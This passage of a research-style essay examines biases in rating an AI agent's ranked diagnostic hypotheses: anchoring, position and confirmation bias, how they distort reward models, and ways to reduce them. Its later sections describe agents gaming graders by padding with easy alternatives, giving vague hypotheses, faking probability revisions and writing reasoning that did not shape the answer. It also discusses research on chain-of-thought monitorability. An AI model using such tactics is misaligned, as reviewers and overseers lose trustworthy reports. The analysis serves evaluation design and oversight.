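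There was no group without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm that wrong advice did with the help that right advice would have given. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendation and relied on their own knowledge would still count towards the gap. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, but every participant received them, so the trial can't measure the harm the errors did.

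The largest effect comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

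| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion (%) | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

More experienced radiologists were less affected, but the effect on them was still large. However, the radiologists saw only one suggestion, while someone reading a list of ten can at least see that other answers exist.

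*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) found that clinicians seldom gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. Clinicians with the suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians seem to have passed over a fair number of correct suggestions. These results are compatible with trials in which planted errors misled physicians, because advice that is mostly right gives people few chances to be misled, and clinicians who are right only about a third of the time unaided have few right answers to lose.

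### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied whether clinicians saw the diagnoses of a customised GPT-4 before or after giving their own. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's diagnoses first. In the other, 43 clinicians wrote down their answers, pasted them into the system with the case, read its response and then kept or revised their answers. Physician graders who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the final answers.

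The AI-first group averaged 85%, while the AI-second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8 points and the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which is statistically significant.

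These scores can't show how strongly the clinicians anchored. The AI scored 87% alone and the clinicians scored 75% on their own, so a clinician who copied the AI would have improved, as would one who learned from it. To distinguish anchoring from learning, an experiment would have to plant errors in the AI's answers and vary whether the clinician or the AI answers first, and none of these trials did both.

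The researchers did find anchoring in the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. In the AI-second cases, the model had already read the clinician's answers but was instructed to disregard them. The 3% is also some evidence against heavy anchoring by clinicians. If the AI-first group wrote their diagnoses after reading the AI's, as described, they hardly ever took all three from it.

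Given the 48% figure, feedback could strengthen confirmation bias. If an engineer tells the agent "I think it's the credential," the agent may rank the credential first, and the engineer will probably rate that list highly. The rating then rewards the agent for repeating the engineer's suspicion.

### Position in preference labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published a dataset of human choices between two responses, with three to five annotators for most pairs. The annotators' combined judgement favoured the response shown second in 41.6% of pairs and the one shown first in 36.5%. The remaining pairs averaged out to a tie. Most of the difference came from weak preferences, with the second response judged "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

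Position may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. When the same annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, they rated the second higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first higher in 33.9%. This is consistent with a real difference in quality, but equally consistent with a position bias that affects both kinds of judgement, because the annotators could see both responses while rating them. Showing the same pairs to other annotators in reverse order would distinguish between these explanations.

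High agreement between annotators wouldn't rule out bias. In this dataset, weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after the team removed outlying judgements and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. But if most annotators lean towards the second response, that shared bias increases their agreement, and a filter that keeps the majority view also keeps the bias.

### Position in language-model judges

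Many of the rewards described earlier use a language model as the judge. Language models are also subject to these biases, though the published figures need careful reading.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges. Each judge read one response at a time, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result, and scored it from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. The researchers varied the order of these descriptions. If every score appears equally often in each position, an unbiased judge should choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time.

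The researchers then ranked four candidates per prompt by their scores. They compared scores from a guide that listed the options in the usual order, 1 to 5, with scores averaged over ten different orders. The winning candidate changed on between 15% and 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. A developer who rewards the best-scoring hypothesis could therefore reward a different one if the guide listed the options in another order. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, because a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two of four candidates the same score, and averaging over ten orders can separate them. This might explain why the winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position in the list.

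When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, moving a quality to a different position also shifted its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5. The same could happen when a judge scores an agent's coverage, ordering and calibration together.

Other studies have judges compare two responses directly, as in the pairwise contests used to rank an agent's hypotheses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, in random order. GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first on 21 of the 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a result chance could easily produce. These counts may not measure a preference for the first response, because the paper uses the letter A both for one particular response and for whichever response came first. If A always means the same response in a pair,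 GPT-4o-mini may just have liked that response better on the 21 questions, regardless of order.

### What carries over to rating an agent's list

A limited search found no study that varied the order or probabilities of an AI agent's ranked hypotheses and had people rate them, though one may exist. The argument that such ratings are biased therefore relies on evidence from diagnosis and preference labelling, which differ substantially from this task in several respects.

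The physicians were diagnosing patients, while a reviewer rates someone else's diagnosis. Reviewing may make people more critical, or it may make them lazier because they never have to produce an answer. The Japanese physicians had two minutes per case and no further tests to consult, whereas an engineer with the logs and half an hour can check the agent's claims. But the engineer also reads the agent's arguments for its conclusion in the trace, while the suggested mammogram ratings came with no argument.

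Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference saw two complete responses without a stated ranking or probabilities, so their preference data can reveal position bias at most. None of the medical trials reordered a list, so these studies don't measure position bias within a ranked list of hypotheses, even for physicians. There is even less evidence on confirmation bias, because no study recorded what raters already suspected, or gave them a suspicion, and then examined their ratings.

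It is still reasonable to expect reviewers' ratings to move towards what the agent shows them. The size of this effect is unknown, and effects measured elsewhere range from slight to very large.

### How the bias enters a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into scores, can include an advantage for the first position. If the hypotheses have true scores s₁ and s₂ and the first position is worth b, the chance that a reviewer prefers the first is

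P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂ + b))).

When the two hypotheses are equally good and b is 0.2, the first wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 55% of the time.

Whether this does harm depends on how the developer chooses the order. Suppose the credential is slightly better than the lock, by 0.1, so that unbiased reviewers would prefer it 52.5% of the time. If a program lists each one first in half of the comparisons, the credential wins 57.4% of the time when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second. The average is still 52.5%, so the reward model learns very nearly the right difference.

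If reviewers always see the agent's own order, with the lock first, the lock wins 52.5% of the time. The reward model then scores the lock 0.1 higher, when it should score it 0.1 lower.

More labels won't correct this when the same hypothesis always comes first. The formula contains only the sum of the quality difference and the position advantage, so more labels make the estimate of that sum more precise but can't separate its two parts. A lock hypothesis that is better than its rival by 0.2, with no position bias, produces the same 55% as one that is equal to its rival but has a position advantage of 0.2.

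The reward model can learn to match the agent's ranking even if it isn't given the order, because it learns which features of a hypothesis's text go with winning. If the agent tends to put database causes first, anchored raters pick them more often, and the reward model learns to score them higher.

Developers normally test a reward model by checking whether it predicts comparisons they set aside. This test wouldn't catch the problem if reviewers also saw those pairs in the agent's order. The first of two equal hypotheses would win 55% of the comparisons, just as the reward model predicts, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated.

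A suspicion that most reviewers share can have the same effect even when the order is random. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, there is no position bias, and each reviewer gives a bonus of 0.5 to the one they already suspected, which makes them choose it 62.2% of the time. If 70% of the reviewers suspect the credential, perhaps because credentials kept expiring last month, and the rest suspect the lock, the credential wins 0.7 × 62.2% + 0.3 × 37.8% = 55% of comparisons. If the reviewers are evenly divided, the bonuses cancel out.

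### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often alternate between collecting new comparisons and training the agent on them. Each round can then build on the previous round's bias.

An agent might blame the lock in 52.5% of its attempts and the credential in 47.5%, although the evidence supports both equally. If a program sorts the causes by these shares before reviewers see them, the lock always comes first. If the first position carries an advantage of 0.2, the reward model scores the lock 0.2 higher than the credential.

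Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Maximising this multiplies the odds of the lock against the credential by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.22, which raises the lock's share to 57.4%. The lock stays in first place, and the next round multiplies its odds by the same factor again.

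The table shows the lock's share over 20 rounds under different assumptions. In the second row, reviewers have no position bias but anchor on the agent's shares, and the push is 0.2 times the logarithm of the current odds. The push starts very small and grows as the agent becomes more confident. In the third row, the credential is actually better by 0.1. In the last row, the penalty is always relative to the original model instead of the previous round's.

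| Assumption | Start (%) | 5 rounds (%) | 10 rounds (%) | 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position advantage of 0.2 | 52.5 | 75 | 89 | 98 |
| Anchoring on the agent's shares | 52.5 | 56 | 65 | 98 |
| Position advantage of 0.2, credential better by 0.1 | 52.5 | 65 | 75 | 89 |
| Position advantage of 0.2, penalty tied to the original model | 52.5 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

In the first two rows, the agent ends up almost certain of a hypothesis that was never better than its rival. These are calculations from assumed values, not measurements, and how quickly the agent's confidence rises depends on β. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the first row would reach 89% after one round, and the last row would also reach 89% but rise no further.

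With a small position bias, the loop can settle near-ties arbitrarily, but it won't keep a clearly better hypothesis in second place. A position advantage of 0.2 can preserve a wrong order only if the better hypothesis is ahead by less than 0.2, which means that unbiased reviewers would prefer it less than 55% of the time. If the credential hypothesis is better by 0.5, reviewers prefer it 57% of the time even from second place. Training then moves it towards first place, where the bias works in its favour.

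If position explained the whole difference in HelpSteer2-Preference, it would give the second response an advantage of only about 0.13. The mammogram results imply a much stronger bias. If we assume that a suggested rating shifts radiologists' judgment by a fixed amount, towards the right rating when the suggestion is right and away from it when it's wrong, the published percentages correspond to a shift of about 0.86 for very experienced radiologists and 1.38 for inexperienced ones. Reviewers who were swayed that much by an agent's first choice would prefer it to an equally good rival 70% or 80% of the time. They would also keep a worse hypothesis on top even where unbiased reviewers would prefer its rival by two to one.

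## Rating procedures meant to reduce these biases

Position bias is the easiest of the three to reduce, because it averages out if a program shuffles the hypotheses for each reviewer. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, shuffled the suggestions for each doctor because doctors might ignore diagnoses low on a list.

Shuffling makes search results much worse because it moves irrelevant ones to the top. It does little harm when reviewers have to mark every hypothesis anyway. But reviewers can't rate the agent's ranking from a shuffled list, and the lock hypothesis still has "0.6" printed beside it wherever it appears.

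### Correcting for position afterwards

A developer can measure the position effect by shuffling only some of the lists, so that most reviewers still see the agent's own order. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains, for search results, that shuffled items are equally good on average in every position, so any difference in feedback between positions must come from position itself.

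Suppose reviewers mark hypotheses out of 10, and a program shuffles 200 of 1,000 three-item lists. In the shuffled lists, the average marks are 6.4 for first place, 6.0 for second and 5.6 for third, so first place adds 0.4 to a mark and third place subtracts 0.4. In one of the other 800 lists, the lock hypothesis is first with 7.0 and the credential hypothesis is second with 6.8. Removing the position effect lowers the lock hypothesis to 6.6 and leaves the credential hypothesis at 6.8, which puts the credential hypothesis ahead.

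The 800 unshuffled lists can't provide this estimate because they mix the position effect with the agent's skill at ranking. The estimate also needs a lot of data. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference in average marks between two places over 200 lists has a standard error of about 0.2, so an effect of 0.4 is barely detectable.

Reweighting suits cases where people approve items and may never read the lower ones. If reviewers read the third hypothesis half as often as the first, each approval in third place counts double. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) estimates such rates by randomly swapping results into the top place. Weighting whole orders is much harder, because ten hypotheses have 3,628,800 possible orders and each rarely occurs. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) reports that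 weighting whole orders leads to enormous variance. Position can also change how people judge the items they do read, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that the usual weights don't correct for that.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, applied a subtraction-style correction to 60,845 ratings of AI answers to work tasks. Experienced workers gave the first 12,640 ratings with the answers in a fixed order and the rest with the answers in random order. The researchers estimated how much the odds of an acceptable answer fall as tasks get longer. The slope was −0.361 in the fixed-order data and −0.243 in the randomised data. Correcting the fixed-order ratings changed the combined estimate only from −0.269 to −0.263.

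This is weak evidence about position because the two orders came from successive survey waves, which may have differed in other ways. The printed formula also seems to add the fixed-order position effect to each rating, which would double the effect instead of removing it, though this may be a misprint.

None of these corrections can repair anchoring on stated probabilities. The agent's 0.6 stays with the lock hypothesis wherever it appears in the list, so if the number raises that hypothesis's rating by a point, it does so in every position, and comparing positions doesn't reveal the effect. A developer could measure the effect by hiding the probabilities on a random share of lists, but removing it from the other ratings would still be difficult because the developer would need to know how strongly each reviewer anchors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates,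 saw an AI's, and on average moved 0.51 of the way towards it. If a reviewer ends at 0.5 after seeing the agent's 0.6, the unaided estimate was 0.4 if the reviewer moved exactly halfway, but about 0.47 if the reviewer moved only a quarter of the way. The correction would also magnify any noise in the ratings.

### Hiding the agent's preference

Hiding the ranks and probabilities avoids the problem if nothing else reveals them. Raters can infer the ranking from a trace that includes the phrase "by far the likeliest cause" about the lock, or from a list with five sentences about the lock and one about the credential. The developer has to remove these clues or show only the logs.

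Hiding also deprives reviewers of useful information. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people online to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high, with help from a model that was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong (%) | Disagreed when it was right (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
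| The prediction and the evidence for it | 73.9 | 17.8 | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2 | 41.3 | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, prediction hidden | 53.3 | 24.4 | 0.27 |

On its own, hiding the model's prediction led people to go along with fewer of its mistakes but also to reject more of its correct answers, so they were no more accurate overall. Showing the evidence for every option recovered most of those correct answers.

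### Evidence for every option, without a recommendation

The third row tests an idea that Tim Miller called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it without having to recommend anything.

Half the model's predictions in the housing experiment were wrong, which favours any method that makes people more sceptical. If the percentages in the table held for a better model, showing the recommendation would cause fewer errors of reliance than the evidence display once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. A developer collecting ratings might still prefer the evidence display, to keep the ratings independent.

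Le and colleagues measured the evidence with a weight,

weight of x for h = ln [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

which is positive when finding x supports hypothesis h and negative when it counts against it. With the probabilities used earlier for the failed job, a refused login has a weight of +2.8 for the credential, −1.2 for the deployment and −2.6 for the lock. A reviewer can easily see which cause these numbers favour, so the display hides the recommendation only in a formal sense. It can also mislead. The lock has the worst weight, but it is still more likely than the deployment (0.10 against 0.03) because it was so much more likely to begin with. Heuer's matrix leaves out prior probabilities in the same way.

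Even without a recommendation, wrong evidence can mislead people. For one house whose true price was high, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant in a follow-up study who saw the full evidence display chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit in an experiment in which 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals had an above-median income.

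| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Its members took significantly longer than people with no AI. Only 63% of them opened the evidence on both sides in every round, which may explain part of the difference from the housing study, where the evidence was always visible. A developer who tries this with reviewers should probably display the evidence by default.

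In both studies, members of the public made their own predictions, whereas here experts would be rating an agent. A newer proposal, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), lets the system rank its hypotheses but treats the ranking as the system's preference, not a decision. Reviewers might anchor on a preference as easily as on a decision.

### Asking for the reviewer's own hypotheses first

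An engineer who writes down possible causes before opening the agent's list can't have taken them from it. Early anchors had a stronger effect in *Bias by Necessity*, which supports writing the causes down first.

A trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues shows that the timing of a list of hypotheses can matter. In it, 297 GPs in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking the patient any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the possibilities that their questions hadn't ruled out. The early list raised accuracy to 69%, from 63% with no list. Accuracy with the late list was 65%, which was not significantly different from having no list.

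The researchers had expected doctors to be less open to suggestions once they had settled on a diagnosis. This resistance is a drawback in a clinic, but it helps a developer who wants an independent opinion. The full list always contained the right diagnosis, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad suggestions. The two groups also saw different lists, which may account for some of the gap.

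Answering before seeing the AI's response doesn't keep a rater's later answers independent of it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already made their own estimates when they moved halfway towards the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first revised their answers after seeing the AI's response, which raised their scores for final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Although revision usually helped, a developer who wants an unanchored rating has to save the first answer and keep any revision separately.

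The extra step takes time. Clinicians in that trial spent 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

Writing a hypothesis down doesn't remove confirmation bias either, and may make a reviewer more attached to that hypothesis. But the developer needs a record of the reviewer's suspicions to test for the bias.

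### What a supplied list does to people's own ideas

After reviewers write their own hypotheses, a developer might give them others to consider. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students gave only a final diagnosis. Others also had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered, either unaided or with an alphabetical checklist of 17 possibilities. The checklist included the right diagnosis for three of each student's six patients, and the researchers warned students that it might be incomplete.

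| Instructions | Right diagnosis on student's own list | Right final diagnosis | Confidence (10–100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | – | 0.49 | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down alternatives | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 3:28 |
| The same, with a checklist that includes the right diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 3:52 |
| The same, with a checklist that omits it | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 4:20 |

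The checklist helped a great deal when it contained the answer. The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 when it didn't could easily be due to chance, and so could the drop in final accuracy. But students with the incomplete checklist were significantly more confident than those who gave only a final diagnosis, even though they were right no more often.

Students in all three groups wrote lists of about the same length, 3.4 to 3.9 diagnoses, so the checklist changed which diagnoses they listed without adding more. An incomplete checklist may also do more harm when people choose a final diagnosis than when they list possible ones. Assuming that every student who gave the right final diagnosis had also listed it, students without a checklist chose it in 77% of the cases where they had listed it, compared with 65% for students whose checklist omitted it. The researchers didn't test this difference.

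An agent's candidate list is also a checklist that may be incomplete. If it includes only the lock and the credential, a reviewer is much like the students in the last row, and may feel more confident without being any better at noticing that the deployment is missing. Reviewers should therefore judge coverage before they see the agent's list. Afterwards, the developer could show them a longer list that combines hypotheses from several agents, other reviewers and past failures. The 0.89 shows that people recognise some good explanations they wouldn't have thought of, though the students were making diagnoses and not rating someone else's.

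### Asking what counts against the favourite

"Consider the opposite" instructions ask people to look for reasons their preferred answer might be wrong. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for ophthalmologists that includes such a prompt. An engineer who favours the lock as the cause might have to name a finding that would be surprising if they were right, such as the refused login.

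Considering the opposite takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to do much. According to *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018), it reduces anchoring somewhat but comes nowhere near eliminating it. Warnings appear even less effective, as software developers who had been warned were still strongly affected by an anchor of two months.

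The Berlin experiment tested a related but vaguer instruction, which asked students to write down alternatives. Their final accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.53, which was not significant. Kämmer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which general checklists against bias also failed to reduce errors substantially. Asking for a specific finding from the logs may work better than asking people to keep an open mind, but that needs testing. Reviewers should answer the question for every hypothesis, because if they have to criticise only the favourite, they may mark it down even when the evidence supports it.

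### Scoring reviewers against later outcomes

A developer can also ask reviewers for probabilities and pay them according to their Brier scores once engineers have found the cause. Reviewers then have a reason to disagree with the agent when they think it is wrong. As with scoring an agent's probabilities, this works only if somebody eventually establishes the correct answer. Payment also can't stop an anchor from influencing reviewers who are trying to be accurate.

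Kornowicz paid participants this way but had no group without the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus helped. It ranged from £6 for a perfect score to nothing for a Brier score of 0.25 or worse, and that cut-off weakens the incentive to be honest. Someone who has no idea about any of the four people scores 0.25 by saying 50% each time and earns nothing. If they claim certainty about all four instead, they have a 1 in 16 chance of winning £6, worth about 38p on average. A bonus of £6 × (1 − Brier score) would avoid this because it needs no cut-off.

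Paying people for accuracy can also encourage them to copy the AI. In that experiment the AI's own Brier score was 0.178, better than the 0.200 of people working alone, so a participant who wanted the bonus had good reason to copy its probability. The developer should therefore score only the probabilities that reviewers give before seeing the agent's.

### Rating a ranking without showing it first

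Hiding the agent's order protects the marks for individual hypotheses, but then reviewers can't rate the order. A two-stage procedure could deal with this:

1. The reviewer reads the logs, without the agent's reasoning, and writes down possible causes.
2. A program adds the agent's hypotheses, merges duplicates and shuffles the list. The reviewer gives each hypothesis a probability, and the program saves these answers.
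3. The program compares the saved probabilities with the agent's order. The reviewer then sees the order, the agent's probabilities and the trace, and comments on them without changing the saved answers.

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's ranking gives the credential a probability of 0.7, the lock 0.2 and the deployment 0.1, while the agent has ranked the lock first, the credential second and the deployment third. The developer can use the reviewer's probabilities to score the agent's order. Its expected reciprocal rank is 0.2 + 0.7/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the best possible order.

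The comments in the last step cover what this comparison misses, such as a good reason to rank a dangerous but unlikely cause first. Anchoring can still bias these comments, so the developer should keep them separate from the blind marks.

This procedure is a proposal, and the trials support only parts of it. Its main weakness is that it treats the reviewer's probabilities as the standard. An agent that is better than its reviewers would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them, and neither stage would remove a suspicion that all the reviewers share. Using several reviewers with different experience would help with shared suspicions, and checking their saved probabilities against the causes that engineers later establish would help with both problems.

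The full procedure is probably too slow to use on every list, but a developer could test it on a sample. Half the reviewers would use it, and the other half would see the agent's ranking from the start. Some of the rankings would be deliberately wrong. If the blind ratings predict the true causes better, particularly where the ranking is wrong, the procedure is worth the extra time.

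## How agents can satisfy the feedback without weighing alternatives

Careful rating procedures keep the agent's ranking from influencing reviewers, but the agent still writes what they read. Suppose the agent investigating the failed job finds the old support ticket, immediately decides that the expired credential is the cause, and then writes a page comparing it with other causes. A reviewer or program that rewards comparisons may give the page high marks, even though the comparison had no effect on the answer.

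### Cheap ways to earn the reward

A grader might give a point for every alternative the agent considers and rejects for a good reason. The agent could then earn two points by rejecting a power cut because other jobs ran that night, and sabotage because nobody had logged in. The database lock is a more serious rival, but ruling it out takes more work and may be impossible, so the agent has the least incentive to mention the strongest alternative.

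An agent can also satisfy the feedback by giving a vague hypothesis. "The job couldn't reach its data" describes both a lock and an expired credential, so a lenient judge would accept it in 90% of failures, compared with 60% for the lock alone. But the engineer who reads it learns almost nothing about what to repair.

An agent can also fake a revision. It reads the login records, sees the refused login, and only then assigns a "starting" probability of 0.3 to the credential hypothesis, followed by a revised one of 0.87. If the grader rewards the rise in log probability, the fake revision scores 1.06 nats. A program can prevent this by saving the agent's probabilities before releasing the test result.

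Hedging can raise an agent's score when the scoring rule isn't proper. Suppose a grader who dislikes overconfidence gives 1 for a right answer, whatever its stated probability, and subtracts the stated probability when the answer is wrong. An agent that is 87% sure then earns 0.87 − 0.13q on average, where q is the probability it states, so it scores highest by stating 0. Under the Brier score, which is proper, stating 0.5 instead of 0.87 would add 0.14 to its average penalty.

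If attempts that include an easy alternative score higher, training makes easy alternatives more common, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues treat long lists as a possible sign of gaming, but some models wrote very long lists without being rewarded for them. MedGemma 4B, a medical model they tested without training, averaged 95 items per list. A model they had trained only to imitate worked answers to multiple-choice questions averaged 142.

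### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues encountered both padding and vagueness when they trained their pathology model. Models added rare diseases to every case, which the researchers trace to unusual cases in the training data. Some additions were impossible, such as a diagnosis that didn't fit the patient's sex. The judge model also tended to accept broad diagnoses that matched many diseases. The paper doesn't report how often either problem occurred.

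The researchers added two checks to the judge's instructions. In the first, conflict detection, the judge looks for a candidate that clearly contradicts the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, or that names a nonexistent disease.

The second check compares each candidate with the plausible but wrong diagnoses in the original case report. A specific diagnosis should match few of them, so the judge rejects a candidate that matches most. For example, if the true diagnosis is Kaposi sarcoma and the report also discusses angiosarcoma and haemangioma, "vascular tumour" matches all three, so the judge rejects it as too vague.

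If a candidate fails either check, the model loses 0.3, and the list seems to lose any credit for a correct diagnosis elsewhere on it. That should deter blanket padding under the position-weighted reward. A correct diagnosis in tenth place earns only about 0.00001 at the temperature used for the first list. If a rare disease triggers the penalty in one case in a hundred, including it reduces the reward by 0.003 on average, far more than it could earn in that position.

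The checks have gaps, though. The judge receives the true diagnosis, the reference diagnoses and the candidates, but not the patient's record, so it cannot tell that ovarian cancer is impossible when a patient with lung cancer is a man. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with reference diagnoses, so the second check had none to use in the other 60%. The judge that assesses the requested tests is also supposed to reject diagnoses too broad to test, which may partly fill that gap.

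Conflict detection may also penalize reasonable candidates, because it compares them with the answer rather than with the evidence the model had. A diagnosis of a benign tumour could count as clearly contradicting a malignant one, even if the tissue description fitted both.

Hua and colleagues didn't train a version without these checks, so the checks' effect is unknown. The instructions for the final test also omit them and require only that the true diagnosis "or a close approximation" be on the list. Vague candidates could therefore have raised the published scores, but probably not by much, because a human expert who reviewed 50 cases found the true diagnosis on 68% of the first lists, close to the model judges' 64.8% across all cases.

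The trained model still gave vague diagnoses. Its list for the woman with the growth on her eyelid included "metastatic tumour" alongside seven specific kinds of metastatic tumour. The second check might well have missed this, because "metastatic tumour", though very broad, wouldn't match a reference list made up of vascular tumours.

### Whether the alternatives affected the decision

In the eyelid case, the model also wrote a comparison that didn't change its list. It had instructions to re-examine the list, remove diagnoses that conflicted with the case and add any it had missed. It wrote a reason against fibroma and one against angiofibroma. For each of the eight metastatic diagnoses, it repeated that the diagnosis couldn't be completely ruled out and needed more evidence. Its final list had the same ten diagnoses in the same order, with fibroma and angiofibroma still at the top.

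The model did revise its lists in two other published cases. It dropped a neuroendocrine tumour from one list because the case had no neuroendocrine features, and it cut the other from ten diagnoses to five. But even when the list changes along with the text, the model may have chosen its answer first and then written reasons to fit it.

An experimenter can test this by editing the text:

1. Save the agent's trace up to the point just before it answers.
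2. Delete one alternative, or change what the trace says about it.
3. Have the agent continue many times from the edited trace and many times from the original.
4. Compare the answers and the stated probabilities, and repeat the test with an irrelevant edit to see how much they vary anyway.

If the agent's written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, relevant edits to it should change the answer. But deleting a weak alternative is a poor test. After the refused login, removing the deployment should raise the credential's probability only from 0.87 to 0.90, so an agent that weighed all three causes properly would barely change its answer.

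A better edit changes evidence that should affect the ranking. Suppose the trace contains a note that this system refuses logins in 5% of lock failures, and the experimenter changes the figure to 90%. By Bayes' rule, the lock should now lead with a probability of 0.66, and the credential should fall to 0.33. An agent that still gives the credential 0.87 evidently didn't use the comparison it wrote.

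The result can still mislead. An agent might ignore the edited figure because it knows from other systems that locks rarely cause refused logins. Invented systems, such as the gene networks that Gogleva and colleagues built, would give it less prior knowledge to rely on. The agent may also think of a deleted alternative again, or notice that the trace no longer makes sense. If the answer does change, that shows the agent used the text, but not that it weighed the evidence well.

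### What measurements of reasoning models add

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and several recent measurements of that text give indirect evidence about whether the models weigh alternatives. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. It found that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. But a chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat and still contain alternatives that played no part in the answer, so a monitorable model's chain of thought may not faithfully show which alternatives it weighed.

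Another approach measures how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study with more than 14,000 tasks. In one, the model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

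These results make it less likely that a model could disguise its whole chain of thought on request. They are weaker evidence about whether it could add alternatives it hasn't weighed, since adding a paragraph on power cuts is presumably easier than avoiding a word for thousands of words of reasoning. Training can also make a way of writing habitual even if the model can't adopt it when instructed to.

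In the March study, reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced this kind of control by more than a factor of ten. Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. Whether control rises or falls evidently depends on the details of the training.

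The November study also found that stronger base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A model that can identify the expired credential without writing anything does not need the alternative hypotheses it lists to reach that answer. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

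### The objection to grading written reasoning

If agents write comparisons they don't use, a developer might try to reward better comparisons. The main objection is that agents may learn to write what graders like, which would make their reasoning less useful to anyone trying to oversee them.

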